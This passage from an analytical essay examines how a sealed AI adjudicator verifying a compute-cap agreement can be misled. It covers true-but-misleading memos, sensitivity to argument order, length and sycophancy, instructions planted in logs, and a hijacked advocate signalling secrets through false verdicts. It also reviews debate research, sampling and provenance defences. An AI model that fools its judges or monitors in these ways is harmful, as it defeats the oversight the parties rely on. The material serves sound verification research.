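In another trial, Mahmud and colleagues let the receiver see the truth about every fact the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped making things up and instead disclosed only the favourable facts. Checking the authenticity of A's records could likewise push A from forgery to selective submission. The receiver was more pessimistic when it could not check claims than when it could. Under unravelling, we would expect the reverse, because silence is most suspicious when an honest party could easily have proved its case. But the trial used only one pair of models, and the version without checks also made claims free, so the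 sender no longer had a financial reason to leave facts out.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other over a price. The better-informed model rarely lied outright but often misled its opponent or withheld information. The less-informed model generally scored 2 or higher on a credulity scale from 0 to 4, and made concessions that moved the price against it. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are only a rough measure.

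A and B can set a rule for missing records rather than leave the inference to the model. They could instruct the model in the agreed prompt to count every unexplained gap against A, or use ordinary code to return NOT COMPLIANT whenever a listed job has no record. Either rule would work for the 800 missing records if B knew that A had run 1,000 jobs, but not for the 12 if A could also keep them off the list.

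## How far can framing move the verdict, and who could answer for the other side?

Even if A handed over every record, it could still choose how to describe them. One of its 12 oversized jobs trained a single model for 20 weeks, in five stretches of four weeks. Each stretch used 90% of the computing that the cap allows for one job, so together they used 4.5 times the cap. A lists the stretches as "five independent jobs" and attaches a technical memo in which its engineers make four points:

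- Each of the five had its own job number, budget and start date.
- No two of them ran at the same time.
- Each loaded its starting weights from storage, which is standard practice.
- Each used less computing than the cap allows for one job.

All four points are true, and the jobs were "independent" in the engineers' sense that none needed another to be running. But most readers would conclude that A trained five models. It trained one, and each stretch loaded the weights the previous stretch had just saved. The submission contains the proof, since the same file fingerprint appears at the end of one stretch's log and at the start of the next, but the two entries are thousands of lines apart.

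A filter can't reject such a memo, because the memo contains no instruction and no false statement, and a developer that really had trained five separate models could submit the same sentences. An adjudicator would be immune to this framing if it reached the same verdict however A worded the facts, but AI judges fall well short of that.

### How easily AI judges change their verdicts

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in each case, so a competent expert could plausibly decide either way. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty AI judges then decided the cases, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two judges.

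One of their trials put the judge in much the same position as A's adjudicator. The judge first decided a case from the facts alone. It then received the facts again with one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had ruled against, and no reply from the other side. In a variant, the judge also saw its own first verdict. A separate trial gave the judge arguments from both sides and then swapped their order. The table shows how often seven of the twenty judges changed their verdicts.

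| Judge | Weights | One unanswered argument | Same, with its first verdict shown | Order of two arguments swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | closed | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | open | 74% | 46% | 24% |
| Magistral Small | open | 86% | 92% | 38% |
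| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | open | 93% | 69% | 26% |

A single unanswered argument changed 7% to 19% of the large closed models' verdicts and 72% to 93% of the open models'. As with prompt injection, A and B face a trade-off, because the models they can inspect most fully are also the easiest to sway.

These cases had no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Framing might sway a strong model less on whether A broke the cap, because that question does have a right answer. But if A and B never wrote down when several runs count as one job, their question would be much like the ones the appeal judges split on.

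A party that receives NOT COMPLIANT may appeal with a new memo, and the parties must decide whether the adjudicator should see its earlier ruling. The four Claude judges changed their verdicts 31 to 59 percentage points more often in the variant that showed them their first verdict. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The GPT judges and the large open models kept their first verdict more often when they could see it.

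### Order, length, authority and rhetoric

Swapping the order of two arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Randomness explains only part of this. When the judges received no arguments, they gave their usual answer to a case 71% to 97% of the time, and for nearly all of them the swap changed more verdicts than that variation would. Party A can choose whether the adjudicator reads the memo before or after the logs, although the experiment did not vary the order of material within one side's submission.

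Running the adjudicator twice with the order reversed is an obvious remedy that can make its verdicts less accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping positions cut the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model, GPT-4o and a Llama model by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Asking the judge to reason step by step worked better for GPT-4o, Llama and Claude.

The effect of length depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges*, the Gemini and Llama judges tended to prefer padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. Suttle and Lillis found a similar split over the number of arguments. The Qwen judges favoured the side that made more of them, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A knows which model will judge it, so it can submit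 a 40-page memo or a single page, whichever that model is more likely to favour.

A could also have a famous engineer sign the memo, or write that most of the industry counts jobs the same way. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists authority, prestige and claims of majority support among the cues that shift an AI judge's scores.

To measure the effect of skilled advocacy, Suttle and Lillis let pairs of AI advocates argue against each other, with each randomly assigned to either side. If the judge decided purely on the merits, each advocate should win about half the time. Their measure is

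$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins in $n$ trials. It is 0 if the advocate makes no difference and 0.5 if one of them always wins. For the strongest advocate against the weakest, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

A low score on this measure doesn't always mean that a model judges independently. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis think some small models appear hard to persuade because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

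It is less clear how much of the effect comes from style. Advocates given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat copies of themselves without it in only 51% to 68% of trials. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did, so the AI judges may have responded to features that the graduates did not value. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard of comparison.

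Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that being right gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. The AI argued as successfully for falsehoods as for truths unless the listener was already confident of the truth. Both studies tested persuasion on people. If AI judges react similarly, A's memo would work best on questions where the adjudicator has no firm view.

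### What happens when one side argues and nobody replies

In an open dispute, B would read the memo and ask where each job's starting weights came from, but in the sealed one nobody does. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and a weaker or less informed judge decides whether to believe it. They usually compare it with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. They want to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the comparison also fits A and B.

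In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The AI advisers could read the stories and quote from them, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In one format, two advisers argued for opposing answers. In the other, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Both formats ran for three rounds with the same overall word limit.

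| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judges' accuracy in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but lowered it when there was only one adviser. A single adviser that always won would leave the judge at 50%, since it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Party A can select its memo in the same way by rehearsing offline, from far more than 16 drafts.

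A single adviser can also win by drawing attention away from the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant passages. A's memo does this by mentioning "storage" but not what was stored there.

The hidden stories probably made debate look more useful than it would be for A and B, whose adjudicator can read all the records. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, and a judge as strong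 as the debaters did worse after a debate. On tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they were allowed to read it.

This suggests that B might gain nearly as much by keeping A's memo out as by having someone answer it. But the adjudicator may overlook evidence it already has. If it has 1,000 job records to read and misses the matching fingerprints, an opponent can draw its attention to them by pointing to the two log entries.

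Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser argue for whichever answer it picked as correct, which is closer to how people normally use AI. The judges believed a single adviser as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they caught far more of its errors but also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers.

### Where later experiments found that debate helps

Debate has continued to help human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser.

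Debate has helped AI judges less reliably than people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain that drop. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change.

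Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false general belief about the topic before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.1% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% after it, so arguments for the truth did not undo the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. If A's definition of "independent" took hold as firmly, a later objection might not correct it. But the researchers put the false belief in the judge's instructions, which A can't change, so a memo would probably have a weaker effect.

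*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the sealed adjudicator. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, much as A argues for its own account. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge could see the problem, the solution and the arguments.

Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings: Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. With the main prompts, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, on a scale to 100 that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. They approved these 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, and how often they rejected right solutions changed little.

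In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solution far less often when there was a critic. Instead, the judge treated the disagreement as conflicting testimony and summarised it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

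### An AI advocate for B inside the enclave

B can't read A's records, but a model working for B could. The process might run like this:

1. B chooses an advocate model and writes it a brief, which might include estimates of A's electricity use and a list of tricks to look for.
2. The enclave loads the advocate and the brief alongside the adjudicator and A's submission.
3. The advocate reads the records and writes its objections, each pointing to particular lines.
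4. The adjudicator checks the objections and decides.
5. The enclave releases the verdict and erases everything else, including the objections.

In the example, the advocate might object that the weights file loaded on day 29 has the same fingerprint as the one saved on day 28. An ordinary program could confirm this, much as one verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' study. The adjudicator would then have to explain away a specific fact, which is harder than dismissing a vague doubt.

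The results of Elasky and colleagues roughly suggest that if A's memo would otherwise produce a false COMPLIANT verdict 30% of the time, a good advocate might reduce that to between 20% and 23%. But the models in that experiment were defending honest mistakes, while A would be misleading on purpose. The advocate might do worse against A, or it might do better because a deliberate trick leaves traces it can look for. More rounds of argument would probably not help much, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit.

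B would have to decide whether its advocate may concede. If the advocate objects in every case, the adjudicator can learn nothing from the objection itself, only from the specific points the advocate makes. If the advocate can concede, as the critics in that experiment could, its silence becomes evidence that A complied, which gives A a reason to try to keep it silent.

Telling an advocate to object doesn't guarantee a good objection either. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue better for positions that match their beliefs. An advocate convinced by the memo might therefore argue B's case badly. B could reduce this risk by having the advocate read the logs and write its first objections before it sees the memo.

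The advocate also has to be about as skilled as whoever wrote A's memo, because in the legal trials the strongest advocate beat the weakest up to 90% of the time. B could train the advocate for the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study, found that training models through debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored. But Carro and colleagues mention another study in which models trained this way learned to exploit the judge.

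### How the advocate could fail or leak

The advocate reads the same untrusted records as the adjudicator, so A can plant instructions for it too. As with a panel of models, the advocate would offer little protection if the same planted text fooled both it and the adjudicator, so it should at least run on a different model from the adjudicator.

A hijacked advocate could also do more harm than no advocate. It might concede, and the adjudicator would take a concession from B's own side seriously. Or it might repeat the planted instruction in its own words, which the adjudicator might trust more than a line in a log. The parties could limit this harm by restricting objections to a fixed form, such as two job numbers, a quotation that a program has verified, and a reason from an agreed list.

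The advocate can, however, also look for injections. Li and colleagues found that asking another language model whether a text contained an attack was a better compromise than the defence that blocked the most attacks, because it interfered less with the judge's normal work.

A has its own reason for concern, because B's advocate could signal a secret by causing a false NOT COMPLIANT verdict, even though it can't send anything out. A closed adjudicator chosen by B could do the same.

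How well this worked would depend on how easily arguments change the adjudicator's verdict. In the legal trials, a single argument changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, so such a signal would rarely get through. With Qwen3-32B, 93% of verdicts changed, so B would nearly always receive the signal. An adjudicator that resists rhetoric therefore protects A's secrets as well as B's interest in a true verdict.

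The advocate might also signal through the time it takes or by crashing, so the enclave would have to make every run last the same amount of time and handle crashes as both sides had agreed beforehand. The parties would also have to choose between open and closed weights for the advocate, as they do for the adjudicator.

B's advocate could even plant its own instruction telling the adjudicator to answer NOT COMPLIANT. A would never see the objections, because they might reveal B's secret brief. A would therefore want its own advocate inside the enclave to read them and reply, which would turn the process into a full debate.

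### What British special advocates can and cannot do

British courts already use a human version of this arrangement. In some national security cases, the government relies on evidence that the other party may not see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, attends the closed part of the hearing and represents that party's interests. Parliament introduced the role in 1997 for immigration appeals involving national security, and in 2013 it allowed closed material proceedings in civil cases generally.

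The special advocate can talk freely with the excluded party until seeing the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate with the party about the case, though the party can still send the advocate written messages. The rule prevents leaks, but it often stops the advocate from asking the one person who might know an innocent explanation for a piece of evidence.

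Some of the strongest criticism of closed proceedings has come from special advocates. In 2011, most of those then serving told the government that the proceedings were inherently unfair. They rarely asked the court for permission to communicate with the excluded side, partly because the government would see the request and learn what they were planning. They also had no practical way to call witnesses.

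The same year, in *Al Rawi v Security Service*, the Supreme Court refused to let judges introduce closed hearings into ordinary civil trials without authority from Parliament. Lord Kerr, one of the judges, said that a judge who sees everything is not necessarily better placed to reach a fair result, because evidence that nobody has been able to challenge can mislead. An adjudicator that reads all 1,000 of A's records with only A's memo to guide it can be misled in the same way.

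The government replied that the alternatives were worse. If a court can't hear secret evidence, the state may have to settle a claim it could have defended, and nobody finds out what happened. Parliament accepted this argument when it passed the 2013 Act.

In a 2009 case brought by terrorism suspects held without trial, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a special advocate could compensate for missing disclosure by testing the secret evidence, but only if the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. The House of Lords applied this reasoning a few months later in *AF (No 3)*, ruling that people under strict control orders must receive at least the gist of the case against them.

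B's equivalent of the gist would be a short statement from A, before the run, of how A interprets the rules. If A had to disclose that it counts every restart as a new job, B could tell its advocate to look for matching weights files. B would learn little from that definition about what A is building.

An AI advocate has a clear advantage over a human one because the enclave can erase it after the hearing, while a human would remember the secrets and might accidentally reveal them even years later. B could also write an AI advocate a brief of thousands of pages and rehearse the advocate on invented records.

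Even if the advocate is erased afterwards, any question it asks B during the hearing reveals information about A's records. The parties could limit how much. If the advocate may ask three questions from an agreed list of 100, the questions reveal at most 20 bits. B's answers could then help the advocate explain a puzzling record, which a special advocate usually has to do alone.

### The independent expert in international arbitration

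International arbitration has a different model, in which someone who works for neither side reads the secret document. The International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence, which many arbitrators follow, cover cases where a party objects to producing a document, perhaps because it contains trade secrets. Sometimes the arbitrators can judge the objection only by reading the document, but would rather not, since they might find it hard to ignore afterwards.

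Under Article 3(8), the arbitrators may then, in exceptional circumstances and after consulting the parties, appoint an independent and impartial expert, bound to confidentiality, to read the document and report on the objection. If the arbitrators uphold the objection, the expert must not disclose the document's contents to them or to the other party.

States have accepted something similar. In a maritime boundary case between Guyana and Suriname, which ended in 2007, the tribunal appointed an independent expert to help resolve a dispute over access to archive files.

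The expert's task is much narrower than the one B needs done. Article 3(8) concerns whether a party must produce a document, and the arbitrators still decide the case on evidence that both sides can see and dispute. The sealed adjudicator uses the hidden records to decide the case.

A neutral expert also has no duty to look for weaknesses in A's account. If the memo about five independent jobs convinced the expert, nobody would argue against it, whereas B's advocate would at least have instructions to try. The expert would be more useful for procedural disputes, such as whether A may black out parts of a log before B's advocate reads it. A and B would still have to find someone they both trusted with A's secrets, and avoiding that was one reason for using an AI adjudicator.

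## Which rules on inputs would leave a party less room?

B's advocate can argue only about the records A has handed over. The agreement can also regulate the handover itself by specifying where records must come from, when A has to commit to them, who picks the ones the adjudicator reads, what form they take, and what happens if one is missing.

### Evidence from a source A does not control

Provenance is evidence of where a record came from and that nobody has changed it since. It works mainly against forgery. If a device signed each log entry as it wrote it, A could not later change a job's recorded length from 20 weeks to two without invalidating the signature.

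*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) starts from a gap in ordinary web security. When Bob opens a statement on his bank's website, encryption protects it on the way to him, but the bank doesn't sign it. If Bob forwards a copy to a lender, the lender can't tell whether he has edited it. Banks could sign their data, but few websites do. The alternative is an oracle, a program that fetches the statement with Bob's login and certifies where it came from. The oracle can run in a trusted execution environment or rely on cryptography alone, and the bank doesn't have to change anything or even know about it.

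Juels and Koushanfar combine an oracle with an attested model and call the result a prop, short for "protected pipeline". The lender receives only the loan decision, with proof that the agreed model reached it from genuine bank documents. Bob may run the documents through a filter first, for instance to black out his address. The proof identifies the filter, so the lender can refuse any filter it hasn't approved. This compromise would suit A and B too. B might approve a filter that removes the names of A's research projects, but not one that removes large jobs.

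Juels and Koushanfar expected authentic inputs to leave less room for manipulation, and later helped test this in a working system. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) lets a user log in to approved websites from inside an enclave, where a model reads the data and answers a fixed question. The enclave signs the answer and a note of the sources. One question was how much a shopper knows about electronics, on a ten-point scale, based on their Amazon purchases.

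A shopper can't rewrite past purchases but can make new ones. Breckenridge and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the purchases that would distort the score most within a given budget. They tried it on histories of 20 purchases worth about $550 in total, and measured the error as the distance to the closest of three leading models' scores. Without an attack, the small open model in the enclave was off by 0.45 points on average. Extra purchases worth $20 raised the error to 1.24 points, and $100 raised it to 1.75. An attacker who could insert any text could push the score as far as they liked for free.

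Authentication therefore penalized manipulation only slightly. The figures are rough, since the three leading models disagreed by 1 to 2 points, and a better search might have done more damage.

A has a bigger advantage than the shopper. πCreds assumes that the websites don't help the user cheat, but A runs the data centres where its records are created, like a shopper who owns the shop and writes the product descriptions. A signature from A's own scheduler would prove only that the scheduler produced the entry. B needs signatures from something A can't control, such as a sensor that B has installed or a chip whose signing key A can't extract. The main drawback of provenance is that such devices have to go inside A's data centres. Even with these devices, a genuine record can contain a planted instruction or a misleading job name.

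Duddu and He mention πCreds but regard it as a tool for a different purpose, and their own system accepts whatever the parties submit.

A later check can also establish provenance. When πCreds audits software, the company submits its code, and the enclave signs the findings together with a fingerprint of that code. Customers then check that the service they use reports the same fingerprint. A and B could extend this to trained models. If every model A deployed had to match the final weights of a job in A's records, a model with no matching job would reveal a gap in those records. A could still hide an oversized job by using the resulting model only in secret.

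### Commitment first, then a random draw

Signing records doesn't stop A from handing over only the favourable ones. To prevent that, A has to commit to all its records before it knows what the adjudicator will ask or which records the adjudicator will read. A could publish one fingerprint every hour, covering everything its chips did in that hour. B then couldn't infer how many jobs A runs from the number of fingerprints, and would notice a missing fingerprint at once.

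Early commitment also makes it harder for A to tailor planted text to the adjudicator. But A has to keep every record in its original form for as long as B may ask about it, and a complete archive is an attractive target for spies.

Once A has committed, the parties can draw the records at random. Suppose A has committed to all 1,000 records, including those of the 12 oversized jobs, and the adjudicator reads 200. The draw misses all 12 with probability

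$$\frac{\binom{988}{200}}{\binom{1000}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

so it catches at least one about 93% of the time. If B put the chance of a breach at 20% beforehand, a clean result cuts it to

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.068}{0.2 \times 0.068 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7%. Two hundred clean records that A had picked itself would have left it at 20%.

| Records drawn | Chance of finding at least one of 12 breaches | B's estimate after a clean result | Chance of finding a single breach |
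|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 72% | 7% | 10% |
| 200 | 93% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 40% |

If A broke the cap with just one huge job out of 1,000, a random draw of 200 jobs would miss it four times out of five. B can do better by drawing hours of chip time instead of jobs, because a large job takes up more of them. Financial auditors use a similar method to make large invoices more likely to come up. If A's other 999 jobs used a tenth of the cap on average and the oversized one used twice the cap, 200 random chip-hours would include part of the oversized job about 98% of the time. This works only if the records give the true size of each job.

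These figures also assume that the adjudicator recognises every breach it reads. If framing gave it a 50% chance of missing each oversized job, a draw of 200 jobs would expose A about 72% of the time rather than 93%. If one planted sentence made it miss every oversized job, a larger draw wouldn't help.

An AI adjudicator could read all 1,000 records, so sampling saves little when the only task is reading. It becomes important when checking a record takes a lot of work, for instance because a trusted machine has to repeat part of the computation. Sampling also keeps most of A's secrets out of the enclave.

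### Jobs that A never recorded

The calculation collapses if A never recorded the 12 oversized jobs. The adjudicator could then read every committed record without finding a breach. Let $u$ be the chance that a guilty A has kept these jobs out of the records. After a clean draw of 200,

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2\,[u + 0.068\,(1-u)]}{0.2\,[u + 0.068\,(1-u)] + 0.8}$$

| Chance that a guilty A left the jobs unrecorded | B's estimate after 200 clean records | B's estimate after reading every record |
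|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If B thinks there is a 50% chance that a guilty A would leave the jobs unrecorded, reading every record instead of 200 lowers its estimate only from 12% to 11%. B would gain far more from evidence that the records are complete.

Reconciliation can supply some of that evidence by comparing the records with a quantity that A can't easily fake, such as electricity use or hours of chip time. Suppose the 988 compliant jobs used a tenth of the cap each, on average, and the 12 oversized jobs used twice the cap each. The compliant jobs then add up to about 99 times the cap, and all 1,000 jobs add up to about 123 times the cap. If A leaves out the 12 oversized jobs, about a fifth of the computing that its chips did will be missing from the records.

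A 5% error in B's estimate of the total would be about six times the cap, enough to hide three of those jobs. The cap is fixed, but the error grows with A's data centres, so a developer ten times as large could hide about 30 such jobs within the same 5%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes estimating the total with sensors such as power meters. It also notes that nobody can yet reliably predict how much computing and power a given AI job should need on given hardware. A could exploit this by blaming the extra electricity on inefficient code. It could also overstate each of the 988 compliant jobs by about a quarter, so that the totals matched. The paper therefore also proposes checking that declared jobs are accurate, for example by re-running parts of them. A would then have to produce code and data that really used the inflated amount of computing.

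Meters can't help with a data centre that B doesn't know about. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that satellite images and intelligence work can reveal the broad scale of a rival's investment in computing and power. But its report assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread the training of one model across many sites with little loss. B would then have to find small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology but depend on how many people know about the hidden computing jobs and how loyal they are.

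### Letting the adjudicator choose what to read

A random draw may select five job records and miss the engineer's message that links them. An adjudicator that can request more records could use what it finds in one log to decide which to request next. The reader of *Auditor in a box* who distrusted uploaded data wanted the box to query the data centre like this. Such querying would make selective submission harder, since A could no longer omit the message by deciding it was irrelevant.

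*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for human auditors of AI companies. Auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of checking methods that the company has selected, and should have access to staff and to records of how the company allocates its computing. The paper grades audits on four levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. The highest level would rule out serious deception, but neither of the top two is feasible yet.

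Direct querying has the same weakness as signed logs, because A's own computers answer the queries. If the adjudicator queries the scheduler for every job above a certain size, A can program the scheduler to leave out 12 of them. Keeping the omission consistent across the scheduler, the storage system and the engineers' messages is harder than preparing a folder of files, but a state could probably manage it for 12 jobs. B would also need someone to check that the connection leads to the systems A really uses. Rinberg suggests having a human auditor return periodically to check this.

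The queries can also show A what the adjudicator suspects. If the adjudicator asks about weights files from day 28, A has time to alter them before answering. Earlier commitments would prevent this. So would copying the whole archive into the enclave before the adjudicator starts looking, but A would then have to expose far more of its secrets to the machine. An adjudicator that browses freely also reads more of what A's staff wrote, so it is more likely to come across a planted instruction.

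### Fixed fields instead of free text

Prompt injection and framing both depend on A's freedom to write prose. The parties can remove most of that freedom by reducing each job to one row of a table:

- start and end times;
- number and type of chips;
- total computation;
- fingerprints of the weights at the start and at the end;
- a purpose code from an agreed list.

A program in the enclave would reject any input that didn't follow the rules. It could replace A's job names and file paths with numbers of its own, so that a file path could not trigger a backdoor.

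In such a table, the fingerprints would link the five stretches of the 20-week job even if A described them as independent in its memo. Ordinary code could then find the matches and compare the total with the cap more reliably than a model could. In the πCreds tests, the best of eight small and medium-sized open models found the highest price among 50 purchases only 83% of the time. Breckenridge and colleagues concede that ordinary code would be better for such questions.

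The drawback is that the table covers only the questions the parties foresaw. A could change a few weights between two stretches so that the fingerprints no longer matched, or train several models separately and merge them. A program checking the table would miss this, though someone reading the engineers' messages might notice. Without any free text, the adjudicator is little better than the cryptographic circuit it was meant to improve on. An honest A also couldn't explain that a job appears twice because the first attempt crashed.

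The parties could compromise by using the table for all 1,000 jobs and admitting prose only for those the program flags. A planted instruction would then have to be in the text about a flagged job, and B could learn how many flagged jobs the adjudicator excused. If the program flagged 12 jobs and the adjudicator excused all 12, B would have reason to object. But this rule would exclude text that could reveal a breach the program missed, so the parties might also let the adjudicator read a random sample of messages and use it to flag jobs, but not to clear them. An instruction planted in the sample could still keep a breach hidden, but it couldn't reverse the program's findings.

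Length limits are a weaker restriction. They stop A from burying the evidence under irrelevant material, but phrases of four words have fooled some AI judges. Any limit that allows a useful sentence therefore also allows an attack. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a related rule. Their program discarded purchases under $10 so that a shopper couldn't flood the model with cheap ones. The rule hardly affected accuracy on the electronics question, but the attacks with $20 and $100 still succeeded. If A and B similarly ignored jobs below 1% of the cap, A could split a large job into hundreds of tiny ones, so the program would have to add up the jobs it discarded.

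### Who loses when a record is missing

The agreement also has to specify what happens if A can't produce a record. A written rule is safer than relying on a language model to treat the missing record as suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and can also make the refusal itself a violation.

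A strict rule would return NOT COMPLIANT whenever the draw selects a record that A can't supply. Selective submission would then fail for any record that A had committed to, but an honest party with unreliable disks could also fail. If each record has a 0.1% chance of being lost by accident, a draw of 200 will include at least one missing record about 18% of the time. Keeping three copies in separate places, each with a 1% chance of loss, would reduce this to about 0.02%. A rule this strict is therefore practical if A knows about it from the start.

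An allowance of 12 missing records would be exactly what A needs. Penalizing a lost record less than a breach would also give A a reason to lose the record. If the parties want an allowance, they should set it in chip-hours. A could then lose the logs of some small tests, but not those of a job that ran for 20 weeks.

A burden of proof can apply to unclear evidence as well as missing evidence. If A has to show that the five jobs were separate, a memo that calls them independent isn't enough, and the adjudicator should ask for the starting weights. This makes framing less useful to A, but an honest A with untidy records will also fail more often. B could abuse the rule by demanding proof of ever more details, so the agreement would have to list what A must prove.

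### A design for rival states

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines several of these rules. It doesn't require A and B to trust the same chip, since a state could tamper with a chip in ways that the other might never detect. The process works as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables of A's AI servers compute hashes of everything that passes. Only the hashes go to B, and A stores the data itself.
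2. A writes a list that states which hashes belong to which activity.
3. B selects hashes at random, possibly months later, and A feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own data centre.
4. A, B and a third party each provide one of these computers. All three check the data against the hashes and A's list, re-run the computation and look for violations.
5. The result leaves the sealed area only if the three computers agree.

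If A can't produce the data for a hash, or the data don't match it, A fails the check outright. If re-running the computation gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the cause might be a false record or a technical fault.

The taps follow fixed rules and never interpret what they record, so a planted instruction can't influence what they capture. It could still affect an AI system that reads the data later, and Cankaya lists resistance to prompt injection as an open problem. However, B can recheck old data with newer software, so A's instruction would also have to work on programs that don't exist yet.

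Cankaya calculates the chance of finding a violation with a slightly different formula,

$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the share of records that break the rules and $n$ is the number checked. For A's 12 in 1,000 and a draw of 200, it gives 91% instead of 93%, because it ignores the fact that the same record can't come up twice. The difference disappears for very large archives, where the result depends only on the share of bad records and the number of checks. With 3,000 checks, B has a 95% chance of catching a party that breaks the rules in 0.1% of its records, whether there are a million records or a billion.

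The design would also guard against unrecorded work by comparing the captured activity with what the hardware could have done. If A reports that some chips were idle, B could have the chips' memory filled with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. Chips secretly running another job would have no room for the data. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes.

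The design is a working draft, and engineers have yet to build or attack several of its parts. By default, its taps watch the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, which reveals what a model is asked and what it answers. A and B's cap on training is harder to check, because a large training job runs on many groups at once. B would have to put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. Guards or cameras would also have to watch the equipment. Cankaya wants to keep the total cost below 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, and ideally below 1%.

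### What nuclear inspectors do with objects they may not see

Arms inspections have combined commitment and selection. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, the host told visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep under covers. The host had to state its numbers before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose.

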